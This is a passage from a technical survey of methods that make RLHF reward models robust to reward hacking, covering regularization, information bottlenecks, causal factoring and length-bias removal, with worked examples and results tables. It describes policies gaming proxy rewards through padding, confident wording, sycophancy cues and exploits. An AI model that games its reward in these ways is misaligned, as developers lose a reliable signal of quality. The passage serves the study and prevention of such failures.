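score = norm of head weights × norm of hidden state × cosine of the angle between them

In their experiments, the norm of the head weights stayed close to 1, so the network widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses mainly through the hidden states. During training, the differences between hidden states grew and became more uneven, with a long tail of very large ones. The hidden states' norms also varied between familiar and unfamiliar text, which could produce extreme scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

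Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, uses the loss

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²

where a batch is the set of pairs that the network processes in one training step. Hong and colleagues describe this as a penalty on extreme scores, but the formula doesn't penalize them directly. The gradient in the paper grows with each response's own score, as it would if the penalty were the average squared score. The following batches show the difference. The third column anticipates a related penalty from another paper.

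| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Squared batch average | Average of (chosen + rejected)² | Average squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −5) and (5, −5) | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| (6, 4) and (−4, −6) | 0 | 100 | 26 |
| (6, 4) and (6, 4) | 25 | 100 | 26 |

If the researchers used the formula as written, the penalty pushes all scores in a batch up or down equally, so it doesn't directly change the gaps between responses. Averaged over many random batches of 128 pairs, it also includes 1/128 of the variance in the pairs' average scores, so it weakly discourages scoring all responses to some prompts high and all responses to others low. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so these shifts don't affect its choice. Any benefit for the policy would have to come indirectly, through changes in the hidden states.

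The hidden states did change, and the reward models became somewhat more accurate on unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues trained on 51,200 pairs of responses written by 17 language models, with ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold standard. They tested the reward models on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar language models or from four new ones. The first row shows accuracy and the others show rank correlation with the gold scores, all averaged over four runs.

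| Test | Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | Qwen2.5 3B, sum-to-zero | Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary | Llama 3.2 3B, sum-to-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts and models | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| New prompts | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.679 | 0.702 |
| New models | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.620 | 0.640 |
| New prompts and models | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.631 |

For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the improvements were all below 0.002. The results with other losses only partly support the diagnosis. A loss that pushed scores further apart did worse than ordinary training in every test, as the diagnosis predicts. But the worst results came from a loss that divided the gap between scores by their size, which stops the network from lowering its loss by inflating the scores. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and that developers should restrain it gently.

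The regularized model was more robust but not simpler in every sense, because its hidden states spread over more directions on the training data. Effective rank measures this spread. In an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on a benchmark. In the regularized one, it was about 33 on both.

The researchers tested the effect on a policy by training it with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. With the ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's gold reward stopped improving halfway through training, but with the regularized one it rose throughout.

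A second experiment used the 8-billion-parameter reward models. As λ increased from 0 to 0.01, accuracy on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where style favors the worse response, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. On easy pairs, where style favors the better one, it fell from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. This is the pattern one would expect from a model that relies less on style. The researchers chose λ = 0.001 for policy training and tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses and a correction adjusts for length:

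| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Ordinary reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Sum-to-zero | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The win rate improved by only 0.6 percentage points. Length fell by much more, which suggests that the penalty reduced the reward for padding.

### A similar penalty in BaseReward

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested a similar penalty while looking for the best way to train reward models that judge responses about images as well as text. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 200,000 comparisons, and added

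λ × average of (chosen score + rejected score)²

to the loss. As they raised λ from 0 to 0.1, scores on several benchmarks generally fell. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length didn't help either. They left both out of their default recipe.

This result doesn't directly contradict that of Hong and colleagues. Both formulas push the average score toward zero without affecting the gap between the two scores in a pair, but Zhang and colleagues apply the push to each pair. In the table of example batches, the second batch incurs no penalty under sum-to-zero regularization but a large one under the BaseReward formula. With batches of 128 pairs and the same λ, the BaseReward formula penalizes differences between prompts 512 times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues also tried values of λ up to 100 times the one that Hong and colleagues used for policy training. Some prompts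 may invite better responses than others, and a reward model trained with this penalty has to learn to keep that difference out of its scores.

The BaseReward ablation compared the versions only on benchmark accuracy, without optimizing a policy against them. Hong and colleagues' penalty didn't raise overall accuracy on RM-Bench either, and they would have missed its effect on length if they had measured only accuracy. The BaseReward result is a good reason not to expect zero-centering to raise benchmark scores, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would have helped a policy.

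### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

Multiplying the rewards by c at a fixed KL coefficient β is the same as changing the coefficient to β/c, so halving every score acts like doubling the KL penalty. Some regularizers may therefore appear to make a reward model more robust when they only keep the policy closer to the reference model. This could affect many experiments, since most RLHF systems include a KL penalty, which Lambert describes as the most popular way to restrain the policy as of 2026.

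Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt. It gives an ordinary response 89% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. The proxy and gold rewards are both 0 for the ordinary response and both 1 for the good one, but the exploit has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of −1. The average gold reward starts at 0.09. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(proxy reward/β) and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the following.

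| Scores multiplied by | β | β/c | KL in nats | Share of exploits | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.61 | 82% | −0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 25% | 0.09 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.13 | 6% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 6% | 0.16 |

Dividing the scores by four turns a perverse failure into an improvement, although the reward model still ranks the exploit first. Raising β from 0.25 to 1 produces the same policy without changing the reward model. In every row, best-of-n would pick the exploit whenever it appeared in the sample.

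Comparing policies at the same KL divergence controls for differences in reward scale. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes this as common practice for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms. Researchers can also use best-of-n, rescale the rewards to a common spread, or set β to zero, although smaller scores can still slow learning when β is zero.

The text-loss experiments have the best controls, because Yang and colleagues used best-of-n and ran PPO with a KL coefficient of zero. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* also reports PPO runs without a KL penalty. The training objective in *RRPO* has no KL term, but Wang and colleagues did not report how far each policy moved from its starting point, so the policy trained with the regularized reward model could still have been optimized less.

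Hong and colleagues used β = 0.05 with both reward models and don't report rescaling the rewards. They showed gold reward over the course of training, so part of the steadier improvement could come from a different effective KL penalty. The change in length is harder to explain this way, because a stronger penalty should have kept responses near their original average of 2,247, but the policy trained with the regularized reward model moved much further from that average than the other policy did. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement in gold reward is due to scale by giving both reward models the same spread of scores on the starting policy's responses and repeating the training.

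## Compressing the reward model's internal representation

The Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes reward hacking partly to the distinctions that a reward model discards. Some methods discard distinctions on purpose, by making the network compute its score from a small internal representation and penalizing any information in it that doesn't help predict preferences. If this works, a policy can't gain reward by changing irrelevant features of a response.

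### The information bottleneck

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. A witness who always reports a fair coin toss correctly provides 1 bit about the toss, and a witness who is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, apply this measure to reward models. Let X be a pair of responses to a prompt, S the network's internal representation of them, and Y the label. The objective is to maximize

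I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

where I stands for mutual information. The first term is what the representation reveals about the label. The second is what it reveals about the responses beyond the label, such as their topic or wording, and β sets how heavily this extra information counts against it.

Nobody can compute these terms directly for text, so InfoRM optimizes a bound. For each response, the language model's final hidden state passes through a layer that outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each of up to 128 dimensions. The network draws a random number from each of these normal distributions, and a small second network turns the numbers into a score. Training minimizes the ordinary comparison loss plus β times the following cost, summed over all dimensions and both responses:

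cost = ½ (m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

This is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. A dimension with m = 0 and s = 1 has zero divergence, but it is pure noise. One with m = 2 and s = 0.5 carries a clear signal and has a divergence of 2.3 nats. With β = 0.1, that adds 0.23 to the loss, which is a third of the loss from scoring every pair equally. The model therefore keeps a signal only if it improves the predictions enough to offset this penalty.

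The bound penalizes all information in the representation, including information about the label. This makes little difference when β is small. Since S depends only on X, the original objective equals (1 + β) × I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S), so at β = 0.1 the bound gives the label about 10% less weight. It matters more that "irrelevant" here means irrelevant to predicting the labels, which isn't the same as irrelevant to quality.

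### InfoRM after reinforcement learning

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a 7-billion-parameter gold model that labeled about 20,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 70 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO. With the largest ordinary proxy, gold reward eventually fell while proxy reward kept rising, and flipping 25% of the labels made this worse. With InfoRM, both rewards kept rising even when labels were flipped. A KL penalty helped the ordinary proxy up to a weight of 0.001, but larger weights limited gold reward. InfoRM outperformed the ordinary proxy at every weight they tried. It also improved as the proxy grew, so limiting information didn't remove the benefit of more parameters.

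They also trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences, using the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the policies. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the InfoRM policy won and lost. The rest were ties. WARM averages the weights of several reward models.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
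| Policy before reinforcement learning | 57.0–16.0 | 57.1–16.6 | 73.1–9.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 54.5–12.0 | 54.2–13.3 | 70.4–11.6 |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 49.0–19.5 | 44.3–11.4 | 68.6–9.8 |
| Ensemble | 43.1–23.8 | 49.3–15.9 | 61.4–10.5 |
| WARM | 41.1–25.5 | 49.3–12.2 | 63.1–18.3 |

The InfoRM policy also wrote much shorter responses than the one trained against an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on held-out pairs would not have predicted these results. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the helpfulness data (73.7% for InfoRM and 73.6% for the ordinary model), although InfoRM did better on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions (46.9% against 40.6%).

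### Outliers as a sign of overoptimization

Miao and colleagues noticed that overoptimized responses tended to lie far from the starting policy's responses in the compressed space. GPT-4 identified the overoptimized responses by looking for excessive caution, departures from the user's request and meaningless repetition. To track them, the researchers grouped the policy's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest response from the starting policy, and added up the distances weighted by cluster size. In a run with an ordinary reward model, this index jumped between steps 600 and 700. They suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

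This only works in a compressed space. In an ordinary reward model's hidden states, outliers were often normal responses.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) replace the clusters with a statistical test. It measures how far a response is from the average starting response, relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the starting responses are normally distributed, only 1% of them should lie beyond a certain distance, so a much larger share during training is a sign of reward hacking. The researchers also subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward during training.

 

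The tests used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone clearly beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, policies trained with it still got worse late in training, and the results against that baseline were close or negative. The table again shows wins and losses.

| Base model | Helpfulness, InfoRM | Harmlessness, InfoRM | Harmlessness, InfoRM with distance penalty |
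|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 64.4–9.9 | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5–9.1 | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Llama3 8B | 63.1–12.1 | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1–14.7 | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |

Compression therefore didn't remove the need to restrain the optimizer. The share of outliers also fell with the distance penalty, but this is weak evidence of less overoptimization because the penalty acts on the same distance used to identify outliers. The GPT-4 comparisons are more independent evidence.

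### Which features survive

An easy cue such as length predicts the labels, so keeping it in the bottleneck helps the reward model fit them. The bottleneck may even keep the cue and drop a subtler feature that takes more information to represent. This would add to simplicity bias, which already favors such cues.

Suppose length predicts 80% of the labels and correctness predicts 95%, with independent errors. Length takes one bit to represent. Correctness depends on eight independent yes-or-no details of the argument, which are useless unless the network has all of them. If the language model combines these details before the bottleneck, the representation needs to hold only the one-bit verdict. If they are combined after the bottleneck, it has to hold all eight. The last two columns show the information about the label minus β times the information held.

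| What the representation holds | Bits about the label | Bits held | Value at β = 0.01 | Value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.28 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Eight details | 0.71 | 8 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Length and eight details | 0.77 | 8.8 | 0.68 | −0.11 |
| Verdict | 0.71 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Length and verdict | 0.77 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

With the weak penalty, the bottleneck keeps length whether or not the language model has already computed the verdict. With the strong penalty, the best choice is to keep the verdict and drop length if the language model has already computed the verdict, as the method's designers hope, but to keep length and drop correctness if it hasn't. A bottleneck limits the information the network holds but not the computation needed to produce it, so it should work better on top of a language model that already represents quality well.

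### A test on mathematics

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a bottleneck can lose the important feature. Its method, CausalRM, splits the representation into a causal part with 128 dimensions and a non-causal part with 512. Only the causal part affects the score. Both parts have a bottleneck penalty, and a decoder must be able to reconstruct the original hidden state from the two together. An adversary learns to predict the labels from the non-causal part, while the rest of the network learns to prevent this.

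The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, then optimized a policy against each with PPO. They also changed only the final answer in correct solutions to make it wrong, and checked whether the reward fell. Pair accuracy and policy accuracy in the table are averages over GSM8K and MATH, while the edits cover seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Policy's accuracy | Reward fell after the edit |
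|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% | – |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 65.0% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 29.1% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 86.1% |

InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the ordinary model but was much less sensitive to whether the final answer was right. The policy trained with InfoRM ended far below its starting point, a perverse failure. This result is consistent with the example, in which a strong penalty removes a feature that takes a lot of information to represent. Both the ordinary and InfoRM reward models tended to give longer solutions lower scores, and the InfoRM policy often stopped before stating a final answer in the required format. It could have stopped early because a preference for short solutions survived the compression.

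The collapse has other possible explanations. Yang and colleagues attribute it largely to the missing answers, which graders count as wrong even if the reasoning is sound. InfoRM also used a penalty weight of 0.1, the best value for Anthropic's harmlessness data, while CausalRM used 0.001. A version of CausalRM without the split should have shown whether the weight mattered, but the paper reports identical accuracy for it and InfoRM on every benchmark, despite describing different weights. So it is unclear whether a weaker bottleneck would have kept the final answer.

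### Length and a planted phrase

CausalRM's average reward for correct solutions barely changed with their length. Its standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, compared with 0.14 without the split.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in dialogue data. A reward model that always preferred the response with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would match 80% of these labels. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of all responses regardless of quality. A reward model that followed the phrase there whenever only one response had it would lose about 9 points of accuracy. On familiar data, the ordinary model lost 11.4 points, InfoRM lost 4.0 and CausalRM lost 1.7.

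InfoRM relied on the phrase less than the ordinary model did, even though the phrase was easy to encode and highly predictive. This counts against the simplest version of the argument about easy cues. InfoRM may have relied on it less because the penalty discourages large values, which limits how far one cue can outweigh everything else. The test is also narrow, because a fixed opening phrase is not the same as agreeing with a user's mistakes, and the researchers did not optimize policies against the reward models trained on this data.

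They did optimize policies on the original dialogue data. On familiar prompts, with another language model as the judge, the CausalRM policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 12.1%. Against the InfoRM policy, it won 45.5% and lost 16.9%.

It is unclear why CausalRM should handle easy cues well. If length predicts the labels, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. The decoder still needs length to reconstruct the hidden state, which favors storing it in the causal part, where it can affect the score. The paper's theorem avoids this problem by assuming data from several environments in which the spurious features vary but the causal ones predict reward in the same way. It also assumes that the learned causal part has the same distribution in every environment, which the training loss doesn't enforce because it uses no information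 about environments. Removing the adversary raised the variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13, so the adversary did help in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Sparse factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, represent each response by 1,024 factors, none of which can be negative. The score is

score = sum over factors of (strength in this response × global weight)

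and the global weights, which are the same for all responses, can't be negative either. The method treats strengths and weights as random quantities and penalizes their divergence from a fixed prior distribution, much as InfoRM does. The design encourages most factors to be near zero. Ideally, length ends up in a factor of its own and that factor gets almost no global weight.

This requires an extra assumption, because the global weights are trained on the same labels as everything else. If a length factor predicts those labels, training tends to give it weight even under a sparsity constraint, which limits how many factors matter but doesn't determine which ones.

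The results after optimization are mixed. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the starting policies, but the averages they give for the starting policies don't match the individual benchmark scores. Recalculated from those scores, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Much of the 7.5-point gain comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. Without TriviaQA, the gain is 2.9 points. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy so many facts, so the TriviaQA improvement may come from a change in how the policy presents answers. For the second policy, four of the five comparison methods had higher recalculated averages than Duan and colleagues' method.

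Direct comparisons were more favorable. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy in 50% of cases and its starting version in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs, preferring the first policy in 51% and the starting version in 31%. Neither comparison included a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. The researchers report that in best-of-n sampling, the ordinary reward model led to overoptimization as KL grew, while the sparse one stayed in line with the gold reward.

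They also measured the correlation between score and length on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the worse response is longer and better formatted. It fell from 0.49 with the ordinary reward model to 0.12 with the sparse one. Yet accuracy on these pairs rose by only 2.7 points and stayed well below 50%, so the sparse model still usually preferred the worse response. The correlation covers responses to many prompts, so it can fall even if the model keeps favoring the longer response to each one. The sparse model may also rely more on formatting than the ordinary one does, an example of what researchers call bias substitution.

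## Removing a known bias from the reward

With penalties and bottlenecks, training determines which features the reward model keeps. A designer who knows that a feature is misleading can remove it directly, whereas CausalRM has to learn which features to exclude. Designers usually target length, because reward models readily learn to use it as a cue. Removing it leaves the reward dependent on one fewer feature, but the policy can still exploit those that remain.

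### Subtracting a feature

*Reward Bias Substitution* describes the basic operation as a projection. The designer takes a set of test responses, measures several features of each, and finds the weighted sum of features that best fits the scores. The weight on a feature is the reward's reliance on it. To remove length, the designer computes

new score = old score − (reliance on length) × length

Suppose a reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and people care only about accuracy. In the test responses, accuracy is unrelated to the other two features. Length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedges. The score's covariance with length is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its covariance with confidence is the same. The two weights have to satisfy

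(weight on length) − 0.5 × (weight on confidence) = 0.5

−0.5 × (weight on length) + (weight on confidence) = 0.5

Both weights are 1, so the new score is confidence + accuracy. A designer who fitted length alone would get a weight of 0.5 and remove only half of the bias. The resulting score would be uncorrelated with length in the test set, but padding would still raise it if confidence stayed the same.

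Suppose we now optimize a policy against each of the old and new scores, with a KL coefficient of 1. In the policy's own responses, length and confidence again have a correlation of −0.5, but longer answers also tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.3). If the features are normally distributed, each feature's average shifts by the sum of the score's weights, each multiplied by the correlation between that weight's feature and the feature being shifted.

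| Feature | Shift with the old score | Shift with length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
| Confidence | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 1 |

Confidence rises twice as much as before, although its weight is still 1. Longer answers hedge more, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down. It had also been raising accuracy a little, and that benefit is now lost. The policy moves slightly less with the new score (1.0 nats instead of 1.3), but this doesn't explain the result. At 1.3 nats, the new score would raise confidence and accuracy by 1.14 each, which is still more confidence and less accuracy than the old score produced.

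### A length penalty in training

*Reward Bias Substitution* calls this kind of shift bias substitution and tests for it in a real training run. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps on general instructions, using the reward

score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

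with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens cost 8 points. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, whose questions have no listed options. On TriviaQA, each response also included a probability that the answer was right. Calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from actual accuracy.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
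|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU held. But at λ = 8 the policy got far more open questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence, and its confidence became less predictive of which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty produced none of them, so reinforcement learning alone isn't the cause.

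The researchers' explanation is that reward models favor confident answers over hedged ones, and a length penalty encourages the policy to drop its hedges. They didn't measure whether the reward relied more on confidence in the new policy's responses, and the explanation fits the results only partly. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of the increase. The rest comes from lower accuracy on trivia questions, which a preference for confident wording doesn't obviously explain.

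The penalty at λ = 8 may also have been too strong. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, and this penalty cut responses to 22 tokens below their original length. At λ = 4, responses ended close to their original length, and the drop in accuracy was within the margin of error (95% interval 0.47 to 0.57). The clear harm therefore appeared only when the penalty made responses much shorter than they were originally. Even at λ = 8, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, because results varied widely across the four seeds.

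The policy might also have exploited sycophancy. The researchers measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, and found no significant change. They also analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described a conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Sycophantic responses, which endorsed the person's behavior, were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore favor sycophancy in such conversations, although the link is only a correlation.

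### Why a fixed test set can't tell success from substitution

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies the result of removing a feature by whether true reward rises or falls after optimization and whether the policy's use of some other misleading feature changes. The following table applies this classification to the earlier reward model. Length is removed in every row, and only the starting policy differs.

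| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

If confidence changes but accuracy doesn't, the substitution is neutral.

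The test set, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so anything computed from them is also the same, including accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and the measured reliance on length. This is the core of the paper's impossibility theorem, which holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every test response. Adding harder pairs or measuring more features doesn't help, because the missing information is how features occur together in the policy's own responses.

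The theorem requires the test set to differ from the starting policy's responses. If the test responses come from that policy and the KL coefficient β is known, researchers can weight each response by e^(score/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimization leads to responses the starting policy rarely produces, which is also when overoptimization is most likely.

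A weakness of the taxonomy is that any change in a misleading feature counts as redirection, even a decrease. In the paper's proof, length and confidence are positively correlated, so removing length makes the policy less confident, yet this still counts as contamination or substitution. The table above uses a negative correlation instead, so confidence rises.

The outcome can also depend on the data used to estimate reliance. Suppose the score includes length + length². Among responses of average length, the estimated reliance on length is 1. In one of the paper's examples, lowering the test set's average length by 1.5 standard deviations changes the estimate to about −1.4, because the curve slopes downward there. Subtracting a negative reliance adds a reward for length. With everything else fixed, the first estimate leads to harmful substitution and the second to a contaminated success.

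To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to optimize a policy against the reward before and after the correction, then compare the true reward and the other misleading features. The paper proves that this is sufficient, which follows almost directly from its definitions. In practice, the researchers recommend the following:

- Use best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two starting policies from different families.
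- Report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as in quality.
- Report the spread of scores before and after the correction, because a change in spread acts like a change in the KL coefficient.
- If quality falls, try subtracting only part of the feature. If some partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information.

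Even this evidence can rule out substitution only among measured features. It also requires a measure of true quality, which developers lack when they rely on a reward model.

### Removing a direction inside the network

Instead of subtracting a measured feature from the score, *One Bias After Another* removes it from the reward model's hidden state. The researchers collect pairs that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as verbose and concise versions of the same correct answer. They average the hidden states of each group, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a linear probe. They then replace each hidden state h with

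h − (p · h) p

which has no component along p. If the verbose answer has a component of 4 along p, the concise one has 1, and the reward head gives that direction a weight of 0.5, the verbose answer loses a lead of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. The method needs no retraining and no formula for how length affects the score. But it also deletes anything else that varies along p, and it leaves any information about length stored in other directions.

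The researchers tested five reward models, four of them recent. To measure length bias, they gave each model math questions with a wrong answer of about 184 words and two versions of a right answer, one of 171 words and one of 477. An unbiased model should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often in both versions. The oldest model favored the long version. Several newer ones favored the short version and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Removing the length direction reduced both biases without lowering accuracy on the concise answers.

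To test the effect of expressing uncertainty, the researchers added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, and hedging correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, every model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had ranked them wrongly. This pattern is desirable because hedging then lowers the reward mainly when the reward model can identify the right answer.

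A linear probe could also reduce position bias, a preference that depends on where an answer appears. It worked poorly for sycophancy and for a preference for particular language models' writing styles. The researchers suggest that no single direction captures these biases because they depend on context and are entangled with real quality. For example, agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right, so a reward model that ignored agreement altogether would lose useful information.

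### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* changes the reward head and leaves the hidden states alone. Its researchers take their benchmark's pairs of good responses and exploits, and keep those in which the reward model prefers the exploit. For each type of exploit, the average difference between the two hidden states gives a direction. If P projects onto the space spanned by these directions and w is the vector of head weights, the new head is

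w − α P w

where α sets the strength of the edit. For a linear head, this gives the same scores as subtracting α P h from every hidden state. HARVE and the linear probe are therefore the same operation, and they differ in how they choose the directions and the strength.

With α = 1, the head ignores the exploit directions. The researchers tuned α separately for each of the eight reward models on a development set and chose values from 1.10 to 2.50. Because these values are all above 1, the edited heads penalize features that they used to reward. At 2.50, the penalty is one and a half times as large as the original reward. This works well if those features nearly always indicate an exploit, but it is risky if good responses sometimes have them.

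The researchers removed from each model the directions for the three or four types of exploit it handled worst. On new examples of those types, the models preferred the good response in 62% of pairs before editing and 86% after (averages calculated from the paper's results for individual models). Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary preference data reached at most about 70%. On other types of exploit, five models improved and three got slightly worse. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 61.7%, but about half of the gain came from one model.

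Some of the changes look like trade-offs between domains. Editing one 3-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on hard chat pairs from 32% to 64% but lowered it on math from 36% to 29%. Removing one of several correlated components can also help much less than removing all of them. The researchers tried to isolate style by splitting each exploit direction into a part shared with general presentation and a remainder. Removing only the style part left average performance on the targeted exploits almost unchanged, and in one model reduced it by 15 points. Removing only the remainder raised the average by 5 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 17.

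The researchers did not optimize a policy against any edited model, so HARVE's results have the limitation described in the impossibility theorem. The negative weights also give a policy a new incentive to avoid whatever the exploit directions represent.

### Two corrections under best-of-64

*Reward Bias Substitution* tested the linear probe for length under best-of-n, along with an earlier method, post-hoc reward calibration, which fits a smooth curve of score against length across all responses and subtracts it from the scores. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter policy wrote 64 responses, and each of the same five reward models picked one. The table shows the average correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt, and the length-adjusted win rate of the new picks against the uncorrected reward model's picks. A win rate of 50% means no change.

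| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, probe | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, probe | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

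Calibration worked by its own measure, reducing the average size of the correlation between length and score across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons calibration made all four newer models favor shorter responses. Three of them ended up with a stronger length bias than they had before. This can happen when some prompts invite both longer and better responses. Length then correlates with score across prompts even if the reward model has no length preference on any single prompt, and subtracting the overall trend creates a bias against longer responses.

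The probe reduced the correlation within prompts for every model and improved the picks of four. It removed most of the Allen model's small bias but made its picks worse, so a smaller measured bias doesn't guarantee better picks. On math problems, the probe raised the accuracy of DeBERTa's picks from 32.8% to 36.4%, while calibration lowered the accuracy of the Allen model's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%. All other changes were 0.6 points or less.

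The paper shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*, so this isn't an independent test of the probe. The researchers used calibration at its default strength rather than tuning it for each model, and they didn't measure other features of the selected responses.

### When removing length helped and when it hurt

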